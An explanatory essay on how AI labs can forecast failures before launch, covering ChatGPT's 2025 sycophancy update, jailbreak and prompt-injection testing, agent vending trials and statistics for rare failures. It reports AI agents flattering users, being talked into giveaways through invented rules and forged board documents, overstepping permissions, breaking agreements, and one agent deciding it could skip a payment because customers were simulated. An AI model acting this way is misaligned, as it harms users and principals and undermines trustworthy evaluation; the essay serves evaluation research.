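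In defence of the people who approved the launch, they had very little evidence to weigh against the good results. Some testers felt that something was off, but nobody had estimated how often the model flattered users or whether it did so more than its predecessor. We also don't know how often the same testers had disliked an update that turned out to be harmless. If they raised doubts about most updates, their doubts about HH would have been weak evidence of a problem.

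But OpenAI could have delayed the update instead of launching or abandoning it. The testers' unease suggested a specific question, which OpenAI could have answered within days by running a small set of prompts on both HH and the version already in use. Delaying a routine update by a week would have done little harm compared with the risk of releasing a faulty one to 500 million people. OpenAI lacked a forecast mainly because it had not prioritized the test that would have produced one. The failure was therefore more one of decision than of prediction, though the most important decision, what to measure, came before launch week. The return to GG was more clearly a matter of judgment, since by then OpenAI knew about the fault and weighed it against the model's other abilities.

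Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it *designed* ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The published evidence supports a weaker claim, that OpenAI trained for approval, watched how often people returned, and got flattery as a result. It doesn't show that anyone wanted the flattery.

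Court documents have added little about the April decision so far. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, which would matter for responsibility if the state could prove it. On sycophancy, the complaint quotes OpenAI's own admission from April 2025, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those internal records would be more informative because they could show what the testers wrote and who read it.

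### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, reliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions would be enough evidence, even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the objections to HH could have stopped the update. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes have volunteers try a model and comment on it in an "alpha" phase before launch.

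Volunteers in an alpha phase can describe problems that ratings would not reveal, so they may catch the kind of fault the public noticed in April. But they are likely to be enthusiasts. A lonely person who is slowly becoming dependent on ChatGPT may never volunteer, or may report that everything is fine.

OpenAI also adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, but it still had commercial reasons to use that feedback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". The *Journal* reported that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing.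 OpenAI set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, when by its own figures about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

The October 2025 test set for emotional reliance came with a similar one for mental health, which covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI calculated the August scores after releasing that version, because neither test set existed at the time.

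### Why a score on hard prompts is not a prevalence

The test covers only difficult conversations, so a score of 0.507 does not mean that ChatGPT encouraged dependence in half of all its replies. The prevalence of a failure also depends on how often difficult conversations occur. Suppose a model fails in half of all difficult cases and never in ordinary ones. If 20 replies in every 100,000 belong to difficult conversations, the prevalence is 10 per 100,000. If 1,000 do, it is 500 per 100,000, although the test score is the same. In reality, a model may also fail in ordinary conversations.

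The choice of prompts can also exaggerate improvement. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10 prompts out of 1,000, but on different ones. If a tester uses only the 10 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 100 per cent, although neither is better overall. The effect is usually smaller because real models share many weaknesses, but it may have contributed to OpenAI's results. On the new sets, failures fell by about 95 per cent for emotional reliance and 90 per cent for mental health, while the company put the overall reduction in unsatisfactory replies at 65 to 80 per cent.

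With the next release, OpenAI could directly compare results on hard prompts with live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers two models released that November, one for quick replies and one that reasons for longer. OpenAI ran the new test sets before launch and also measured how often bad replies occurred during the A/B tests. It used A/B testing better than it had in April, because it now looked for a specified failure as well as approval. However, the failures were so rare and the tests so small that most of the live estimates were very uncertain.

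GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking both did slightly worse than their predecessors on hard prompts testing emotional reliance. In live use, Instant also appeared to do slightly worse, though OpenAI had low confidence in that result. Thinking did better in live use, and OpenAI had high confidence in that result, so the hard prompts were misleading for Thinking. One reason may be that these prompts are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. A model can become worse at recovering from such conversations while becoming better at avoiding them.

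OpenAI released both models and said it was further investigating their performance on emotional reliance. Unlike in April, when it launched an update without measuring the relevant failure, the company measured a possible decline in November and judged it acceptable. The system card doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have held a model back.

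## Can red teams predict how users will talk an assistant out of its rules?

A/B tests and graded prompts mostly show how a model responds to people who use it in good faith. Some users will try to get round its rules, adapting their approach to its responses. A red team can show before launch that users could do this by building rapport with the model. Predicting how often they will succeed is harder, because the testers would have to resemble the users in skill, persistence and motive.

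### How a red-team campaign works

A lab decides which failures matter most and recruits people who are likely to find them, such as its own staff, outside specialists or members of the public. For Dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, OpenAI chose highly technical testers who already knew its models well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers both Dots and the model behind them, the testers had to make an agent disclose sensitive information or act beyond its user's instructions. They worked in realistic workspaces filled with invented data and often posed as coworkers or online services.

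When a tester's attack succeeds, the lab tries to fix the cause and repeats the attack. OpenAI changed the rules that tell Dots when to ask for approval, then retested some of the scenarios. A lab can also keep successful attacks and run them on every later model, which engineers call regression testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, which are language models whose task is to make another model fail. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red to produce attacks for both training and testing.

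Replaying a fixed set of old attacks can show whether a known weakness has returned, but it is little help in predicting what users will try after the model refuses. Microsoft stress-tested its chatbot Tay but missed the approach that hostile users found. If a lab has also trained its model on the recorded attacks, a high score may show only that the model has learned to recognise them. Users have plenty of other approaches to try. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found that classic principles of persuasion from research on people could also make a model more likely to break its rules.

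### Static tests and attackers that adapt

For GPT-6 Astra's static test, automated attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The score is the share of prompts for which the model refuses to give unsafe help. OpenAI took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, one that had produced none of Astra's training data. If Astra had learned to resist only the attackers it trained against, it should have done worse on that half.

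Astra refused at high rates, and more often than two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that it expected the older models to score lower because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison may exaggerate progress, as with OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance.

In OpenAI's adaptive test, the attacker reads each reply and adjusts its strategy over many turns. OpenAI reports a worst-case score, so with a budget of 50 attempts, for example, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all 50. Astra did better than earlier models here too, against held-out attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those in training. This is stronger evidence than the static score because the attackers could respond to Astra's refusals. But OpenAI built both groups of attackers, and users may think of approaches that neither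 group would try.

In an earlier test of this kind, GPT-5.5 Instant resisted adaptive attackers less well than GPT-5.3 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The attackers used strategies from internal red-teaming exercises. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" and said it was still revising the test. It released the model, as it had released GPT-5.1 despite lower scores on emotional reliance.

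OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, such as classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Getting help with a weapon from ChatGPT would therefore be harder than the test scores suggest. But the classifiers may not help an airline whose assistant is about to grant a forbidden refund, because nothing in that conversation looks dangerous.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

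Suppose an assistant gives in to 2 per cent of attempts, and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that the assistant resists them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the attacker has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a lab cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.2 per cent, an attacker needs about 500 attempts to reach nearly the same odds, which is a lot for one person but very few for a product with millions of users.

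The same model can look almost perfect or fairly weak, depending on how a lab reports the result. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks on average. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 testing arenas. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally difficult, those figures would mean failure rates of about 0.6 and 2.1 per cent per attempt. The two tests used different attacks, so part of the gap between Astra's results may come from differences in difficulty.

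Real attempts are not independent, which can make eventual success less or more likely than if they were. If a model always gives in to one request in 50 and never to the other 49, its average failure rate is 2 per cent, but repeating a refused request achieves nothing. Attackers can also learn from their attempts. Over 50 independent attempts with a 2 per cent chance each, the overall chance of success is 64 per cent, but it rises to 84 per cent if the first ten teach the attacker enough to double the chance on each of the other 40. People who succeed can tell others how they did it, which can make a rare failure common. Within a single conversation, each concession stays in the text that the model reads before its next reply, where it may make a further concession more likely.

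The grader's mistakes accumulate too. OpenAI expects worst-case scores to vary more as the number of attempts grows, because both the model and the grader have to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of harmless replies as unsafe, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails has about a 22 per cent chance of appearing to fail at least once in 50 attempts.

### A simulated shop and a real one

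The same job is rarely tested both in simulation and in a real trial, but running a vending machine has been. In February 2025, two founders of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation of a small vending business. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to email suppliers, stock the machine and set prices, in runs of up to 2,000 messages. A formula took the place of customers, calculating each day's sales from the price of each product, the range on offer, the date and the weather.

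Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst runs resulted from confusion. In one, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. The simulation used an equation in place of customers who could ask for discounts, so it could not show whether the agent would grant one.

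Anthropic and Andon Labs then opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how well the simulated results carried over. In this experiment, Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius and took requests from employees on Slack. Anthropic reports that employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But employees talked it into providing many discount codes, and it gave away goods including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

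Claudius refused dangerous requests but gave discounts to customers who haggled, so its resistance to the former did not predict how it would handle the latter. A jailbreak test that scores only harmful assistance would have counted the refusals as successes and missed the discounts. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argued in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that simulated safety tests fail to capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure.

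Other shops soon had the same problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. On most days, users tried several times to fool each deployment's agents. The company found all of its agents "very sycophantic", and they commonly gave discounts that their instructions prohibited. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, but someone had to be there to do it. Andon Labs acknowledges that such eager testers make the setting less realistic, so the report establishes what kind of failure to expect but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in a typical office.

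### What the second phase predicted

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got better research tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, giveaways fell by half, and loss-making weeks became rare. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic had more success with a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

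Discounts fell partly because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken weaker pressure on Claudius for stronger resistance. Some employees had moved on to other tricks. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human colleague had won the job. A red team's falling success rate is evidence of a safer model only if the testers are trying as hard as before.

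Anthropic therefore asked journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* to take over the testing in November 2025. Joanna Stern described the trial in an article that To Vima also carried. The original version of Claudius, still running on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules strictly while only a handful of people could write to it, but became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists gained access. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it declared a day of free goods. Another then cited a made-up company rule, and Claudius cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, which it gave away, and it lost more than $1,000 overall.

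The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, at first rejected requests for lower prices. Then a reporter produced forged board documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

The earlier trials correctly predicted that customers would talk the agent into giveaways, but the second phase's better sales figures gave no sign that the improved version would also fail within weeks. The people who tested that version had more energy than Anthropic's staff and different knowledge, including how boardroom coups work. A lab that wants to predict how the public will behave needs to keep recruiting new testers, because people who have spent months with one system become less like its future users.

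The trial does not show how often an agent would fail in an ordinary shop. The journalists were trying to break the agent, and they risked nothing by doing so. Anthropic had not added defences against manipulation, and Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules more easily as its message history grew. If so, a short test would have missed the problem, even with skilled testers.

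### When the customers are not testers

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Some of the ordinary customers at these businesses put pressure on the agents too. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about these projects, Petersson (2026) describes a café in Stockholm run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a customer claimed to have been given a 99 per cent discount, the agent explained how to get a barista to apply it. Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because Gemini was so easy to fool.

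GPT-5.5 seemed much harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer's offer of publicity in return for something free, which Petersson thought might have been worth accepting. A test of social pressure has to include reasonable requests, because otherwise an agent that refuses everyone would get a perfect score. We can't tell from the café which model has better judgment, because Gemini ran it during the unusual publicity of its opening and GPT-5.5 took over later.

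Andon Labs has also updated its simulation, which now includes adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Simulated customers can demand refunds too. The score is still the money an agent makes, so it may not reflect how the agent treats people. Vending Times (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, after breaking 11 agreements with competing agents.

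Making simulated customers more realistic does not help if the model still detects the simulation. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that treats customers as unreal may give them more or less than it would give real ones, and a tester cannot tell which from the simulation alone.

To reduce this problem, Andon Labs copies the history of a real business into a simulation and repeats one decision many times. It tried this after a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request. In 25 repetitions per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. The original incident showed only that the failure was possible, but the repetitions gave a rough rate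 for that request. They did not include a listener who keeps coming back with new arguments.

### Agents with access to accounts

Claudius could lose some snacks and a games console, but Dots can do more damage because each one has its own cloud computer and browser, works with the user's connected tools, and follows up by email, text message and Slack. People other than the user, such as a supplier, a colleague or a stranger, can also write to the agent and pressure it. The user then bears the consequences of any concession without having seen the conversation.

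OpenAI ran two tests of whether malicious emails could get Dots to do things such as disclose private information or divert a payment. In the bulk test, an agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. Over 100 runs, none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the iterative test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote an email, using the agent's earlier responses to improve it. None of 2,638 attempts succeeded. These results are strong evidence that Dots resist this kind of email.

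A rapport jailbreak requires an attacker who adapts and a target that remembers their earlier exchanges. In the bulk test, the agent's history built up, but OpenAI does not describe the senders as responding to the agent's replies. In the iterative test, the attacker adapted, but each new email went to an agent with no memory of the previous attacks. Neither test therefore reproduces a correspondent who spends weeks building rapport and then asks for a favour.

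The human testers came closer, because posing as a coworker is a form of social pressure. They found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought approval, and OpenAI reports that its new rules mitigated these in the scenarios it retested. OpenAI was still addressing some known vulnerabilities at launch. It considered them acceptable because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. But permissive instructions may be common for an agent that OpenAI advertises as able to "handle everything", and an attack that rarely works can still be worth repeating when sending another message takes little effort. OpenAI's account of the Dots tests doesn't mention testers slowly building rapport with the agent, or customers haggling with it when it acts as a seller.

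Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that agents overstep their permissions more often in a longer series of tasks, even without an attacker. Dots had to carry out related tasks while working out for themselves how their permissions changed. OpenAI found moderate overreach in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent with ten, though none of the violations was severe. Giving the agent an explicit budget for reasoning improved results in the longer runs. A manipulative correspondent who deliberately blurred what the user had authorised might raise these rates, but OpenAI did not test this in the long series.

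OpenAI's main protection is to make Dots ask the user before important actions, which resembles the procedures that helped Claudius. OpenAI also tested a separate model that reviews certain actions and can block them. This reviewer was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, and a manipulative correspondent would try to create that uncertainty. As Seymour Cash showed, a second agent adds little protection if the same story persuades both agents.

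To forecast how Dots will respond to social pressure, OpenAI would need testers who write to the same agent for weeks and ask for small favours as well as secrets. It would also have to score concessions that harm only the user, such as an unnecessary refund or a meeting moved to suit a persistent salesperson, because a grader that looks for stolen data would miss them.

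## How much testing does it take to see a rare failure?

A lab can miss a rare failure because its test is too small, even if it has the right testers, looks for the right failure and uses an accurate grader. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 produced about 32 failures of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies after release. At ten million replies a day, that would be about 3,200 failures daily, but a test of ordinary size would probably find none.

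### What a clean result rules out

A lab that grades a random sample of 1,000 of this model's replies from ordinary conversations should expect 1,000 × 0.00032 = 0.32 failures. Each reply has a 99.968 per cent chance of being fine, so the chance of a perfect score is 0.99968¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 73 per cent.

A perfect score does rule out high failure rates. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate *p* that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For rare failures, *p* is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 replies, the upper limit is therefore about 300 per 100,000. The lab still can't tell whether the model never fails, fails 32 times per 100,000 replies, or fails several times as often.

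The same equation gives the number of replies the lab needs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 32 per 100,000, it needs about 9,400. If it saw one failure, the lab would still know little about how often the failure occurs, since a single failure in 9,400 replies is compatible with any rate from less than 1 to nearly 60 per 100,000.

The rule of three also assumes independent trials. In OpenAI's bulk email test of Dots, none of 16,600 attacks succeeded, so the rule would put the success rate below 0.018 per cent. But the test was 100 runs of 166 attacks each. If every run used the same 166 emails, the lab learned much more about those emails than about new ones an attacker might write. If we count only 166 independent attacks, the bound rises to 1.8 per cent.

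Hard prompts produce failures much sooner than random ones, but scores on them do not measure how common those failures are in ordinary use. A lab may reasonably accept this limitation for the gravest risks. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* recommends traditional evaluations for rare but severe risks, because a sample of ordinary conversations may not contain a single relevant case.

### Telling two models apart

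Before a launch, a lab usually wants to know whether the new model is worse than the old one. GPT-5.4's predecessor had 12.6 failures per 100,000 replies, against 32.1 for GPT-5.4. To tell two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, a test needs about *n* replies from each model, where

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the models were equally good, the test would wrongly show a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would miss a real difference of this size one time in five. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two rates. For rates of 12.6 and 32.1 per 100,000, the formula gives about 92,000 replies from each model.

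The size of the difference matters as much as the rarity of the failure, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The first two rows below use invented rates, and the last uses the slight fall that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-5.4.

| Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Replies needed from each model | Failures expected, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 430 | 22 and 43 |
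| 100 | 200 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 12.6 | 32.1 | 92,000 | 12 and 30 |
| 12.6 | 10.6 | 4.6 million | 570 and 480 |

These numbers are too low for a live test, because replies to the same user are not independent. Someone who confides in an assistant every night may receive many bad replies, while someone who asks about spreadsheets receives none. If 30 failures all come from three people, the lab has effectively observed three independent cases, and a different random sample of users could easily have included none of those people.

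Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of replies per user and *ρ* measures how alike one user's replies are. For a rare failure, *ρ* is roughly the chance that a second reply to the same user is bad, given that the first was. With 20 replies per user and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the test needs about 180,000 replies from each model. If each user's replies were all good or all bad, *ρ* would be 1, and the lab would need 92,000 users for each model, however many replies each user received.

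Grading errors also increase the number of replies needed. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, both rates rise by about 10 per 100,000. The gap between them stays the same but is harder to detect, so the number of replies needed rises from 92,000 to about 134,000. A grader that misses half the failures halves the gap and doubles the number needed. Tracking many failures at once also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, a lab has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a standard correction for this nearly doubles the sample again.

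Even so, a large company has enough users to run such a test. At 20 replies per person, 180,000 replies come from 9,000 people, which is less than 0.002 per cent of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If the company grades the replies for a rare failure, a small live test can therefore detect when that failure becomes more than twice as common, but it can't confirm a slight improvement.

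The flattery in the April 2025 update was so obvious that it was probably far more common than 32 in 100,000. If the share of flattering replies had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, about 430 independent replies from each model would have been enough to show the increase. OpenAI's A/B test was therefore very likely large enough to find the problem, if the company had counted sycophantic replies.

### Rates per reply, per conversation and per user

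A lab cannot work out how many people are affected from the failure rate per reply alone. Suppose 2,000 people each have five conversations in a week, with ten replies per conversation. That makes 10,000 conversations and 100,000 replies, and 32 of the replies are failures.

If each failure reaches a different person, 32 of 10,000 conversations contain a failure, or 320 per 100,000, and 32 of 2,000 users see one, or 1,600 per 100,000. If instead each affected conversation contains four failures and each affected person has two such conversations, the failures reach eight conversations and four people. The rates are then 80 per 100,000 conversations and 200 per 100,000 users. Both cases have the same rate of 32 per 100,000 replies, but the first affects eight times as many people.

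The share of users who encounter at least one failure equals the failure rate per reply times the average number of replies per user, divided by the average number of failures per affected user. The same formula works for conversations.

OpenAI estimates that 0.03 per cent of messages and 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, which suggests that these messages are heavily concentrated among a small group of users. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, the users in that group would have sent about ten such messages each.

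A rate per user also depends on the period measured. In the example, a person receives 2,600 replies in a year. If failures occurred at random, more than half of all users would receive at least one that year. If the same few people received them every week, the yearly rate per user would stay at 0.2 per cent, but each of those people would receive about 400 bad replies. A lab should therefore publish the number of failures per affected user alongside the rate per reply.

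### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

When a failure is too rare to appear in a test of practical size, a lab can try to forecast it from how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on the randomness in a model's replies. For example, a model may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. The share of replies that show the failure is the prompt's elicitation probability, which a lab can estimate even when the first reply looks harmless.

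The forecast is for the worst prompt in a set, the one with the highest elicitation probability. A larger set will usually contain a worse one. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests how fast the maximum should grow. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the worst score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger sets.

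For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure once in 10,000 replies, and the worst of 1,000 prompts causes one once in 1,000. As powers of ten, those probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of what it was. The straight line implies that it will shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a failure probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

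Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, mostly on very small probabilities, and the average error was about fiftyfold. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

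In most of these tests, the failure was one exact sentence, and the researchers could read its probability directly from the model. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full replies and looked for a telltale word. There the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst prompt would cause the failure in more than half of its replies.

A lab could apply the method to emotional reliance by sampling many replies to each of 1,000 real conversations. It could then forecast how badly the model would handle the most difficult conversation in a million, which an average rate does not show. But Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and post-launch prompts come from the same source, and they did not test the effect of changes in user behaviour. The assumption fails when users adapt to each refusal or bring a new kind of problem to a more personal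 model.

### Oversampling and correcting for it

A lab can also save effort by grading more replies from the kinds of conversation where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 32 in every 100,000 replies are failures, and 30 of those 32 occur in the 1 per cent of replies that belong to emotionally intense conversations. The failure rate in that group is 3 per cent, so a lab that grades 1,000 of its replies should find about 30 failures, whereas 1,000 random replies would probably contain none. Because the group makes up a hundredth of all replies, the lab divides 3 per cent by 100, which gives 30 per 100,000 overall. Without this correction, its estimate would be almost a hundred times too high.

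The lab must also sample the other 99 per cent, because its idea of where failures occur may be wrong. If it grades only 1,000 of those replies and finds no failures, the rate there could still be as high as 300 per 100,000 by the rule of three, ten times the figure for the part it measured carefully. To lower that limit to 10 per 100,000, it needs 30,000 replies without a failure. Oversampling saves a lot of grading, but much less than the first 1,000 replies would suggest.

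OpenAI's sampling tool LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) picks out the most valuable data for safety evaluation. It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which are simple programs that estimate the probability that an item belongs to a category. Such a tool can find more failures for the same effort. To estimate how common a failure is, the lab must also know how likely the tool was to pick each conversation, so that it can correct for the uneven sampling.

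A lab can also oversample bad *replies* by making the model worse on purpose. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to produce a less safe copy. They sampled replies from the copy and weighted each bad one by the original's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. If the copy writes a certain bad reply 20 per cent of the time and the original writes it once in 10,000, that reply has a weight of 0.0005. In 1,000 samples the copy writes it about 200 times, and 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 equals the original's rate of 1 in 10,000.

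This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to reach similar estimates on small open models. It also worked for sycophancy, which Angell and colleagues measured on 20 leading questions. They chose questions likely to draw out flattery, so the results don't show how often it happens in everyday use. In their tests of harmful requests, wording made a large difference. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one hateful request about once in a million samples, but to a reworded version 19 per cent of the time. A precise rate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of users ask the same question in their own words.

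In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to estimate the original model's rate. This identified which requests would ever succeed as accurately as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many replies. They suggest applying the method to whole conversations, which would suit rapport jailbreaks, but they tested only single requests.

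In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a way to estimate small probabilities without access to the model's internals. The method breaks a small probability into larger ones, so that 1 in 10,000 becomes four successive steps of 1 in 10, each of which a modest sample can measure. They used it to study excessively long and repetitive replies to artificial prompts, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common such replies will be after release.

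### Harm without a bad reply

All these methods need something that a grader can mark as a failure. Angell and colleagues outline a version for longer conversations, in which a simulated user writes each new message. Its estimates would depend on how accurately the simulation imitates real users. OpenAI has also had models search past conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged as the conversation went on, even when nobody reported an error. This search can find harm that develops over a conversation, and a lab could use it to decide which conversations to oversample.

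But suppose a lonely student gradually stops calling friends while an assistant answers kindly every night. If a grader correctly passes every reply, the measured failure rate is zero. Sampling more replies or weighting them differently can't change that, because none of the replies is bad.

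## Do studies with people predict dependence on an assistant?

To find out whether that student is losing touch with friends, researchers have to ask the student at least twice, weeks apart. Several groups have followed chatbot users this way. But a lab can use their results as a forecast only if the chatbot caused the changes they found and the next model is likely to have the same effect.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

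The first large trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms a person's life.

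*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the study finished it, or 39 per cent. People who disliked the daily chats, or whose lives became difficult that month, may have been more likely to leave.

Among those who finished, voice users ended up slightly less dependent than text users who had spent the same time chatting. The regression coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the engaging voice also led people to talk longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 with text. If talking longer makes people more dependent, a comparison at equal times leaves out that part of the voice's effect. A lab forecasting the effect of a new voice needs the total difference, including the effect of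 any extra use.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the researchers didn't assign people to use it more. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier, without either causing the other. The link was also modest. In Phang and colleagues' analysis, time spent accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

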